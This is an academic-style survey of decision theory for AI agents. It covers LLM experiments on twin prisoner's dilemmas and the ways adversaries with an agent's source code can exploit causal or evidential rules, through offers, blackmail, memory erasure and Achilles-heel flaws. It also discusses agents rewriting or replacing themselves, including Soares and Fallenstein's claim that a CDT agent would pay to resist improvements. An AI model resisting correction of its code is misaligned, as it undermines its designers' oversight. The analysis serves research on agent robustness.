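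Further training can change a model's opinion about decision theory, a possibility that Oesterheld and colleagues had wondered about after publishing an earlier set of Newcomb-like questions in 2024. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory, even though the questions were abstract. Its other answers mostly favoured theories such as FDT and updateless decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 of their answers.

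A model may not act on the decision theory it prefers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* looks at why models cooperate when they learn that the other player resembles them. Another model searched their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was an important one for every model in every scenario. "Superrational" reasoning, the argument that a similar player will reach the same decision, became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the two players' joint welfare was mostly absent. If the written reasoning reflects what drives their choices, these models cooperate for roughly the reason EDT or FDT would give, not out of kindness. A few models instead assumed that the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did.

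Language models are similarly rational when they compete, but how much they cooperate varies between developers and between generations of models, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). A business that upgrades the model inside its agent may therefore change how the agent treats copies and strangers, even if the agent's instructions stay the same. It would have to test each new version on the kinds of choice the agent actually makes, rather than rely on the model's opinion about Newcomb's problem.

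### Do formal theories apply to trained systems?

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that research like MIRI's would help with systems of this sort, and gave it about a 10% chance of being very helpful. He admired MIRI's decision theory as philosophy, but he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix its faults. Someone might manage to describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal reasoner, but the description could be too unlike the network's actual workings to be useful.

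Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to this general kind of doubt by saying that the group wanted to understand what good reasoning and good decisions are, so that people would be less confused when they built powerful systems. It wasn't looking for a rule to install. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah argued that updateless decision theory does little to explain game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Another participant replied that older theories, including causal decision theory and probability theory, had helped people build those programs.

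Dewey's doubt about installing a theory still looks right. The closest attempt, the infra-Bayesian agent, can handle only toy problems. Bensinger's aim is more realistic, and Bell and colleagues' theorem is a good example of what pursuing it can achieve. They can use the rewards alone to work out where a learner may settle, without looking inside the learner or assuming that anyone gave it a decision theory.

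Their theorem doesn't cover language models, which developers usually train with methods that adjust the policy directly. Bell and colleagues leave those methods to later research. But the same reasoning may explain why Kimi's opinions moved the way they did. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Topper's simulation, each twin gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. If the twins' answers are sampled separately and each twin is rewarded for its own result, defecting earns 3 more than cooperating whatever the other twin does, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy.

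The way a designer assigns rewards helps determine which rule the agent learns, as Oesterheld found for agents that an overseer scores, so she can influence the rule before training begins. If she rewards each twin for the pair's total, cooperating earns 3 more than defecting whatever the other twin does, and an agent whose learning converges will learn to cooperate.

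## When other agents choose the situation

People who know which rule an agent follows may seek out the cases where it fails, so its designer can't assume that those cases will stay rare. A physicist using an approximate theory doesn't have this problem, because nature doesn't seek out the cases where the theory fails. Suppose a trading agent receives a million offers a year, and its rule goes badly wrong on a kind of offer that normally makes up one in a million. If the offers come from people who know nothing about the rule, the agent will make about one such mistake a year. But a trader who discovers the mistake and can profit from it will repeat the offer all day, making the failure common.

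Whether anyone sets up a situation to exploit an agent's decision theory depends on who gains from it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem pays out up to $1,001,000 a game and gets nothing back, so no business would set up that game to exploit causal agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, grant that someone might think causal decision theory (CDT) is wrong about Newcomb's problem and still use it, because the problem hardly ever comes up. They then describe a similar problem in which the causal agent's money goes to the person who set it up. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of XOR blackmail, a researcher with access to a trading program's source code poses the same danger to evidential decision theory (EDT).

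### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

If he buys a box, the probability that she failed to predict this and put $3 in it is 0.25. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and since its price is $1, he loses an average of 25 cents. An agent that follows EDT works this out beforehand and buys nothing.

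A causal agent reasons that his choice can't change what is in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted B1 and B2, and let p₀ be his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. Each box contains money unless she predicted that he would take it, so

P($3 in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P($3 in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected profit of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he can treat his choice as evidence, and he then agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

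The error bound from earlier still holds. Outcomes range from −$1 to $2. If the buyer is sure that the seller expected a sale and thinks either box was equally likely to be the predicted choice, CDT and EDT differ by 0.25 in the probability they assign to the chosen box containing money, which gives a bound of $0.75 per offer. But the seller can repeat the offer as often as the buyer will accept it, or raise the stakes by charging $1 million for a box that may contain $3 million.

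She can make a profit even if she is right less than 75% of the time. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) will do. With an accuracy of 51%, she could offer $2.02. A causal agent values the better box at $1.01 or more, but she pays out only 0.49 × $2.02, or 99 cents, on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors online by predicting its opponents' moves. Its reported wins outnumbered its losses by 61% after about 2.2 million rounds, as of October 2020.

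### A certain loss in two steps

A defender of CDT might not be troubled by an expected loss, since the two camps disagree about how to calculate expected values. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents.

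On Monday, a causal agent predicts his choice on Tuesday as he would any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose 25 cents and pays 20 cents instead. He loses the 20 cents whatever the seller predicted, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

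He pays on Monday because of the rule he will use on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew that it would follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller would prefer him to refuse on Monday, because she expects to make 25 cents on Tuesday. So the two-step version is a stronger argument against CDT, even though the seller expects to make more money from the single offer.

### How defenders of CDT reply

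One reply in defense of CDT is that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough. This is somewhat plausible for a person trying hard to be unpredictable, but if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can run it and see what it does. The defender would then have to say that such a program can't really be following CDT.

The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't predict how it will land, the buyer finds the $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. But under CDT, tossing the coin never looks better than buying the more promising box. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it then causes a loss, so a causal agent goes back to buying a box outright.

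In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a version of CDT in which a choice must still look best at the moment the agent makes it. Buying either box fails this test, because once the buyer settles on one, the other looks better. Buying nothing fails too, since both boxes then look full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he profits on average and does better than an evidential agent. If she can, nothing he might do is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who says that rationality doesn't determine what to do here. Schwarz has also written that he isn't sure what to say about such problems in general. A program has to return some answer, so a designer who adopts this version of CDT has to add a rule for the cases where the theory doesn't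 give one.

Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A follows C). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a debt of $100 in the box before it. If the agent expects to keep its box, it thinks the next one contains $100, so swapping looks $40 better. If it expects to swap, it thinks its current box contains the debt and the next one is empty, so swapping still looks $40 better. A causal agent therefore always swaps, and if the predictor is never wrong, it pays $60 for an empty box. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor treats the two agents differently, as in Newcomb's problem, because she puts a debt in the first box only for agents she expects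 to swap. This may show that the causal agent isn't irrational, but its owner still loses $60.

Another reply is that CDT isn't meant for these situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a defender comparing the test to judging a car by how it performs underwater. Engineers similarly limit Newton's mechanics to a domain of validity. This is a good answer if the owner can keep the agent out of these situations, but here the seller has a financial reason to create them.

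A defender can also say that plans often change when circumstances do. Before a brain scan that will inform the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box. After the scan, if it hasn't committed, it takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this change, because the agent loses its influence over the money when the scan happens. But the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

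Several changes to CDT would help. If the agent chooses a whole plan on Monday by causal reasoning and sticks to it, it won't pay the 20 cents, but it will still buy a box on Tuesday. Oddly, an unrelated earlier decision can also change what this kind of agent does later. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. It follows the plan it would have chosen before its first decision, so it takes one box. If it had no decision to make about the peppermint, its first decision would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes.

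The agent could instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. Under one set B1 is probably empty, and under another B2 is, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a defender of CDT could accept this repair.

Risk aversion also helps to some extent. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) considers an agent that can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. The predictor puts all $100 in the box she expects the agent to leave, or $50 in each if she expects it to take the envelope. Under ordinary CDT, at least one box always has an expected value of at least $50, so the agent never takes the envelope. Solomon's agent gives less weight to its chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring the probability.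 If it thinks the predictor had a 50% chance of predicting the envelope and a 25% chance of predicting each box, it values each box at $31.25 and takes the $40.

If we apply the same squaring rule to the Adversarial Offer, a 50% chance of the prize counts as 25%. The seller can then be sure of a sale only if the prize is more than $4. To profit from a prize that large, she has to predict the agent's choice correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with just over 50% when the agent is not risk-averse. An opponent who has the agent's source code will easily exceed 75%.

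Changing the theory has drawbacks too. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that a plausible theory can't satisfy Savage's sure thing principle unless its advice can change while the agent makes up its mind. Roughly, the principle is that if you would choose an act whether you learned that some event will happen or that it won't, you should choose it without knowing.

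Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, worries that the dispute will turn into an unproductive clash of intuitions about cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their own case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". A designer can judge that case by how much money the agent loses, and it is at least a good reason not to let a predictable program that follows plain CDT buy things from people who can read its code.

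### Dicing with Death

In 2014, Arif Ahmed added a coin to the Death in Damascus problem. For a small fee, the traveller can toss the coin to choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death can't predict how it will land.

Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d. Tossing the coin is worth 5 − d. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 10 × P(Death is in Damascus), and staying in Damascus is worth 10 × P(Death is in Aleppo). These two values add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and a causal agent never pays for the coin. Under EDT, choosing either city without the coin is worth almost nothing, so an evidential agent pays.

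Schwarz replied in a blog post, also called *Dicing with death*, that a causal agent might stay undecided until something other than her reasons settles where she goes. What happens then depends on what Death can foresee.

| What Death can foresee | Average for an undecided causal agent | Average for an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| only the coin | 5 | 0 |
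| only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| both | 0 | 0 |

In Ahmed's case, Death foresees only how the traveller's indecision will end. Schwarz thinks CDT doesn't even recommend staying undecided here, since an undecided traveller can be certain of meeting Death. CDT therefore recommends nothing, which he finds a little awkward. But he doubts that paying for the coin is obviously right. Suppose the fee were both the traveller's arms. If she were nearly certain that she would toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo instead would give her a fair chance of surviving with her arms.

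Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, doubts that Death could foresee what someone will decide but not how a coin will land, and compares two penalty kicks. In each, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads her movements as she kicks, she should use the gadget. But if he makes his guess when she walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, Lu thinks she should not, because nothing she does now can affect him. This is the usual causal argument. A coach might reject it because, if the goalkeeper really foresees 99% of the shots that kickers aim for themselves, a team will score from half its penalties if it always uses the gadget and from one in a hundred if it never does.

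Solomon points out that risk aversion doesn't help here, because the coin is as risky as either city. He suggests the traveller should be indifferent to the coin. Death is already in one city or the other, so her chance of dying in each is either 0 or 1, and the coin gives her the average. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) doesn't think it is a problem for CDT that its advice changes as the agent deliberates.

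Schwarz's table is useful whoever is right about the traveller, because a designer can find out which row applies to her agent. An opponent who has the agent's code can predict what it will choose when undecided if it breaks ties alphabetically or with a random-number generator whose starting value is in the code, but not if it uses noise from a physical device that nobody else can read.

### An evidential agent that gives itself away

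An opponent who can predict an evidential agent may also do better against it than against a causal one. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game with a demon who is excellent at predicting strategies. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it only to the agent. The agent announces "up" or "down", and then the demon tries to guess how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are:

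| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | up | 40 | 400 |
| heads | down | 0 | 0 |
| tails | up | 28 | 40 |
| tails | down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, any sensible agent announces "up". After tails, an evidential agent reasons that if it announces "up", the demon will have foreseen that it always does so and will learn nothing from the announcement. The agent will then get 28 or 40 with equal probability, or 34 on average. If it announces "down", the demon will have foreseen that too and will guess tails, so the agent will get 44. It therefore announces "down". But since it does this after tails, "up" always means heads, so the agent hardly ever gets the 400 and averages 42.

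Under the version of CDT that Gallow defends, the agent announces "up" both times, the demon has to guess, and the average payoff is 127. Weatherson points out that CDT is a family of theories, so other versions may give different advice. He also shows that the comparison is fragile, because the evidential agent would do better if the prize of 400 were below 60, even though neither agent considers that prize when the coin lands tails.

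The evidential agent goes wrong because it decides after seeing the coin. An updateless agent would compare whole policies and choose to always announce "up", which is worth 127. This demon only wants to learn something the agent knows, as the other side does in most negotiations, and isn't trying to hurt anyone.

### Achilles heels

Casper (2020) generalises from cases like these in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. His Achilles Heel hypothesis is that a very capable agent, even a superintelligent one, may keep a flaw in its reasoning that makes it choose obviously badly when an adversary sets up the right situation. An Achilles heel must be a flaw that design or training can introduce, that persists, and that causes failures in niche situations while doing little or no harm in ordinary ones.

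Casper surveys nine candidates, including CDT and EDT themselves. One is an aversion to assigning probabilities without data. Suppose an agent with this aversion holds one of two envelopes, knowing only that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. It may reason that if its envelope holds X dollars, the other is equally likely to hold 2X or ½X, and so is worth 1.25X on average. That is at least $2 more than it has, so it pays $1 to switch. The same argument then applies to the envelope it just gave up, so it pays another $1 to switch back.

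In another of Casper's examples, the opponent can erase the agent's memory. A company tosses a fair coin while the agent is off, then wakes the agent once on heads or twice on tails, erasing its memory in between. Before the toss, the agent accepts a bet that pays $16 on tails and costs $13 on heads. Each time it wakes, the company offers a bet that pays $11 on heads and costs $9 on tails. A causal agent that still gives heads a probability of one half accepts every time. After heads it has lost $13 and won $11, and after tails it has won $16 and lost $9 twice, so it is $2 poorer either way. An evidential agent refuses the second bet, because accepting it once is evidence that it would accept it both times. But Casper describes another pair of bets that costs an evidential agent $2 for certain. The company can guarantee these losses without predicting the toss, as long as it knows the agent's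 decision rule and can restart the agent.

The hypothesis is only that great capability doesn't rule out such flaws. This is very likely true, since a causal agent will buy a box in the Adversarial Offer however clever it is. But Casper reports no experiments, so a designer can't learn from his survey how likely a given system is to have one. He also grants that there is no special reason to expect an AI to follow one set of principles all the time.

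Casper's case is weakest on whether such a flaw would persist. An agent that learns about its flaw may be able to correct for it, and Casper says most Achilles heels aren't stable by default if the agent can build other systems. He also considers whether people could deliberately give an AI such a flaw to control it, but sees two difficulties with using bad bets for this. A powerful agent might take the million dollars and ignore the rules of the game. And if the agent does respond to offers of reward, people could bribe it honestly without giving it a flaw.

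### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects an argument that developers will train such weaknesses away. Its proponents claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Since this would make the agent less competent, they conclude that advanced AI will end up maximising expected utility.

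Bales points to company boards that decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so someone could charge it a fee for each swap until it was back at the option it started with. Companies with such boards survive in fierce competition, so presumably either the weakness costs them little or majority voting has benefits that make up for it. He adds that many animals come closer than humans do to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

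Immunity to exploitation is also less valuable than it seems. A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. Such an opponent can usually exploit the agent in another way, such as by lying to it or knowing more about the stock market. Developers could instead put the same effort into making the agent better at finance. Full consistency may also require more computation than any system can perform. Bales concludes that competitive pressure will probably push AI some way towards being unexploitable, most strongly in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

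This seems right about advanced AI in general, but it is less reassuring about software that trades with strangers. Unlike a board, such software may face the same choice thousands of times a day, and outsiders are more likely to have a complete record of its preferences. Someone who has a program's source code can search it for weaknesses at leisure, and Bales mentions in a footnote that this might change the balance. Greater capability may not solve the problem either, because opponents can become more capable too. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes a similar point about bargaining between advanced AIs.

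Bales sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT, and the exploitation he considers depends on the agent having inconsistent preferences. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has consistent preferences about money and maximises expected utility at every step. An AI could therefore satisfy all the axioms that Bales discusses and still keep buying from the seller at an expected loss.

### A losing case for every theory

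*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct, for any given decision theory, a case in which it does worse than some alternative. Call the theory XDT. An agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this situation, and holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it. The agent knows all this.

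If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it permits either, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that always recommends the transparent box does at least as well as XDT and sometimes better. A theory patched to handle this case would face a new case built around the patch.

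In Skalse's case, the person who fills the boxes only has to work out what XDT recommends, not predict the agent. Working that out must be possible if anyone is going to follow XDT. Every agent finds the same boxes with the same contents, so a defender of XDT can't use the usual defence of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, that causal agents face worse options.

Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories face different problems, because an agent that knows it follows XDT has different expectations about what it will do. He thinks this may work, but it would also mean that a causalist and an evidentialist who know their own theories don't face the same problem in Newcomb's case, so we could no longer compare the two theories by their followers' winnings.

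Skalse also considers the reply that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. That seems sensible, but someone who follows a different theory and takes the $2,000 isn't making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and he isn't sure how to make sense of that.

The case shows that a designer can't guarantee that no other rule will ever do better than hers. It is much less worrying than the Adversarial Offer, because an agent whose rule recommends the transparent box still gets $1,000, and the person who filled the boxes pays it. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly argue that anyone can invent a problem that rewards agents for following a rival theory, but that this doesn't provide a general way to make an agent hand over money when it could have refused.

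### Fair problems

The usual way to protect a theory from contrived cases is to judge it only on fair problems, where agents that would behave alike get the same results. This excludes Casper's mind police, a powerful being that destroys any agent it catches using a particular decision theory, and Lu's demon, who punishes people for deliberating as causal decision theorists. No choice would help the victims, so their bad results are not evidence of how well they choose.

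The restriction to fair problems doesn't exclude Skalse's case, at least on a literal reading, because everyone who takes the opaque box gets the same amount, whatever theory they follow. So even on fair problems, no theory always does at least as well as every rival.

But the restriction still preserves a weaker guarantee. Suppose the agent's average payoff in a problem depends only on its policy, and the agent has accurate beliefs about how it does. If the agent picks the best policy before it observes anything, it will do at least as well on average as it would by ignoring every offer, since that is one of the policies it could pick. Such an agent doesn't buy a box, pay the 20 cents or pay the XOR blackmailer. The guarantee fails if an opponent can give the agent false beliefs, as Pascal's mugger tries to do.

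Real opponents can be unfair. An online shop could charge higher prices to every agent that runs on a certain company's model, regardless of how those agents would behave. A rival could refuse to deal with agents known to follow functional decision theory. In a footnote, Casper argues that for any agent whose workings others can inspect, there will always be situations in which it can't carry out the best policy, however it reasons. A better decision rule wouldn't fix this, but the designer may be able to conceal the rule or, as Schwarz advised, choose one that nobody wants to punish.

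The fairness test is therefore a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't describe where an agent will be safe. If a designer tests her agent only on fair problems, she needs some other reason to think that nobody will give it an unfair one.

### What a claim of validity must say about opponents

The expected harm from a rule's failures was earlier a sum over situations, each weighted by its probability. A designer can estimate those probabilities from experience when nobody is choosing the situations. When an opponent is, past frequencies are a poor guide, because the opponent may not have found the weakness yet. A cautious designer would replace that part of the sum with

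N · max H(R, s)

where s ranges over the situations that the opponent can create, H(R, s) is the harm that rule R does in s, and N is the number of times the opponent can create one. To put a number on this, she has to state what opponents know, how well they predict the agent and what they can offer it.

An opponent who knows the agent's decision theory can do more damage if they also know how the agent breaks ties, or can run private copies of it or erase its memory. If the designer's claim that the agent is safe depends on secrecy, it stops being true when the code leaks.

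How accurate a seller must be to profit depends on the size of the prizes. A causal buyer who is sure that the seller expected a sale, and who thinks she was equally likely to predict either box, will buy once the prize is slightly more than twice the price. If the seller is right with probability a, she can then make almost 2a − 1 dollars on average for each dollar he pays. This limit is 2 cents at an accuracy of 51%, 50 cents at 75% and 98 cents at 99%. A designer could therefore state that her agent loses on average no more than 2 cents per dollar to sellers who are right at most 51% of the time, if it has the same beliefs about them as this buyer. She would need evidence about both the sellers' accuracy and the agent's beliefs.

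The size of the loss depends on what opponents can offer the agent. The designer has to know the largest sum at stake in one deal, how many deals the agent can make, and whether it can always walk away. Her guarantee would be different if opponents could threaten the agent as well as offer it deals.

These quantities all change over time. A seller learns more about the agent from every sale, so the accuracy the designer measured may be too low within months. Sellers who predict badly also lose money and leave, so the agent increasingly deals with those who predict well. If the designer averages accuracy over everyone who might make the agent an offer, she will underestimate the accuracy of the sellers it actually faces.

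## What happens when the agent can rewrite or replace itself

An agent that can edit its own code, or build another program and hand control to it, might notice that its decision rule is losing it money and adopt a better one. A designer could then start with a rule that has known failures and leave the agent to repair it, but the agent would have to choose the replacement using the rule it already has.

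### Why a causal agent would replace itself

A designer who accepts causal decision theory (CDT) would install a one-boxer if a predictor was going to read the code later. A CDT agent that can edit its own code has the same reason to turn itself into a one-boxer. Suppose it learns on Monday that a predictor who is right 99% of the time will study its code on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. It expects $11,000 if it stays as it is and $990,000 if it changes, so it would pay up to $979,000 to stop following CDT.

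A prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy shows that the timing matters a great deal. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose first that someone copies the agent at noon, that each copy may rewrite itself at one o'clock, and that the copies play at two. Let p be the agent's probability that the other copy will cooperate. Rewriting itself has no effect on the other copy, so p is the same whether or not the agent does it. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, it expects 2p. If it leaves itself alone and defects, it expects 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is more, so it leaves itself alone. The other copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

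Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself at eleven, before anyone copies it. The copy will inherit whatever the agent installs, so installing cooperation brings 2 and installing defection brings 1. The agent rewrites itself to cooperate. (This assumes that neither program will be able to tell whether it is the original. If they could, a selfish agent would have the copy cooperate and the original defect, for a payoff of 3.)

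People call the replacement that a CDT agent would build Son-of-CDT. It cooperates with copies that inherit the change and defects against copies that someone made earlier. In the notation used so far, a CDT agent that can replace itself at time t picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P_t(o | do(code = π)) · U(o)

where P_t stands for its probabilities at time t, and do(code = π) means installing a program that follows π. The new program then sticks to π, even when a fresh causal calculation would favour something else. An updateless agent also chooses a whole policy, but it uses the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Son-of-CDT uses those of the moment when its parent replaced itself, and its parent treated everything that had already happened as fixed.

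The order of copying and rewriting therefore matters for the company whose 1,000 agents share a server. If one agent can rewrite itself before the company copies it, it will program itself to limit its use of the server, because otherwise every copy will overuse the server and end up with a payoff of −9. If the company makes the copies first and then lets each one edit its own code, each will calculate that restraint would lower its own payoff by 0.99 and change nothing else, so they will all keep overusing the server.

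A resemblance doesn't count merely because it arose after the agent changed its decision theory, however. Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines a woman who adopts Son-of-CDT's rule at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote along with like-minded friends. He expects her to take account of her resemblance to them if it arose the summer after her birthday but not if it arose the summer before, a distinction he considers arbitrary. His opponent doubted that she would take account of either resemblance, since changing herself doesn't cause her friends to vote. The opponent seems right if she and her friends merely read the same books the summer after. If she persuaded them to adopt her new way of thinking, her change helped cause their votes, and she would take account of the resemblance as Bensinger expects.

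### The blackmailer who kept the old code

Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case, Retro Blackmail, that a CDT agent can't escape by rewriting itself. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy trading agent. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. The researcher knows this, and he predicts from the original code whether the agent will rewrite itself and whether it will pay.

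An agent disposed to rewrite itself so that it always refuses would be safe, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and keep the virus to himself. But a CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself can't affect his prediction, which depends on the code it already has. If he has predicted payment, the virus is coming, and an agent bound to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If he has predicted refusal, the change makes no difference. Since the change can only hurt, the agent doesn't make it, and the researcher, who foresees this too, collects the $100 million.

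The agent may even pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the researcher has predicted it will pay, it expects the change to cost it $50 million, so it would pay $49 million to stop somebody else from making the change. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent won't reach a satisfactory decision rule by improving itself, and that it will resist some improvements. They think evidential decision theory (EDT) is unstable for similar reasons.

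The agent's designer writes the code before the researcher steals it, so her choice helps cause his prediction. Even if she accepts CDT herself, she should design the agent to refuse the blackmail from the start. Retro Blackmail is therefore a reason not to release a plain CDT agent and trust it to fix itself later, because by the time the agent can edit its code, it may be too late to affect the prediction.

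### Michael Cohen's case for starting with CDT

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argues that people should still build an agent that uses causal decision theory. He assumes that the agent has the goals its makers want it to have.

Suppose first that the choice of code can affect the world only through the actions of the agent running it. Then, for any utility function, no agent does better than a causal decision theorist. This assumption is close to the dualism that Everitt and colleagues describe, in which nothing in the environment reacts to the agent's internal workings.

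If the code can affect the world in other ways, Cohen writes, "all bets are off". The best program then depends on who else exists and how they treat different programs, but a CDT agent can work this out. If some agents had a grudge against one kind of program, for example, the CDT agent would build another kind. It may conclude that its computer would be better used running something else, then shut itself down and run that instead. Cohen defines son-of-CDT as whatever program makes the best use of the available energy, hardware, sensors and means of acting, and he doesn't expect it to have a neat formula.

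Cohen thinks that no new decision theory will outperform Son-of-CDT, and that a designer can get Son-of-CDT just by running a CDT agent. He counts it in CDT's favour that nobody has fully defined an agent that follows functional decision theory. In a 2018 discussion, he gave a superintelligent causal decision theorist with the right goals a more than 99% chance of securing humanity's future, and suggested that decision theory researchers move to other problems.

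Cohen defines Son-of-CDT as the best program, but a CDT agent will build the program it expects to have the best effects from that moment on. The two are the same only if the agent's beliefs are accurate, it is able to write the program, and nobody important has already reacted to its original code. A commenter on Cohen's post challenged the last condition, pointing out that the successor would still choose badly in any Newcomb-like problem that the original agent was "born into". Cohen granted that a CDT agent would do badly in such problems while it was running, but thought this would soon stop mattering because something better would have taken over. But the successor does no better against the researcher in Retro Blackmail, so that problem remains after the original agent is replaced.

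Cohen's argument is much stronger if the alternative is a program that people can't write. A human designer can tell her agent to refuse the kinds of blackmail she has thought of, but a very capable agent might find hundreds of weaknesses that she would miss. If it can remove most of them, the benefit could far exceed its losses to people who hold its old code. This depends on whether the agent is that capable and survives long enough to find and remove them.

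### The $9.99 demand

In his 2018 reply to Cohen, Yudkowsky used the ultimatum game. One player proposes a way to split $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer follows CDT and the responder follows a logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes FDT. The responder predictably rejects anything less than $9.99. The proposer can't change this, and a cent is better than nothing, so it offers $9.99.

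Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't replace itself with a tougher agent before any such opponent existed. Yudkowsky answered that the CDT agent would expect the LDT agent to make the same demand of any successor. A successor that refused would get nothing, so the CDT agent would build one that offers $9.99. The weakness would then pass to each new generation. In his view, the CDT agent fails to see that the LDT agent has already simulated its reasoning and chosen the demand because of the result.

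Cohen replied that the LDT agent would need to tell which agents are the CDT agent's offspring, and that there is no clear way to do this. An agent's actions can bring other agents into existence anywhere and by any route. He considered three definitions of offspring.

- Offspring might include every agent that comes into being after a CDT agent has existed. But there have already been humans who followed CDT, so the LDT agent would have to bully everyone.
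- It might include only later agents with similar goals to a CDT agent's. Then no agent with human-like goals would be safe, whatever theory its designer chose.
- It might include agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, along with any that those agents made on purpose, and so on. But some of the people working on AI follow CDT, or once did, or have parents who did, so their machines would count too.

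Under each definition, a designer would gain nothing by choosing FDT. Cohen also points out that a responder who judges agents by their ancestry makes the problem unfair by FDT's own standard, and he doubts that competent agents would bully everyone in practice.

Yudkowsky responded that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents will tend to converge on, so an LDT agent can recognise it without knowing what built it. Cohen disagreed, arguing that the program a CDT agent builds depends on which opponents it expects. If there is any kind of agent that LDT agents treat fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind.

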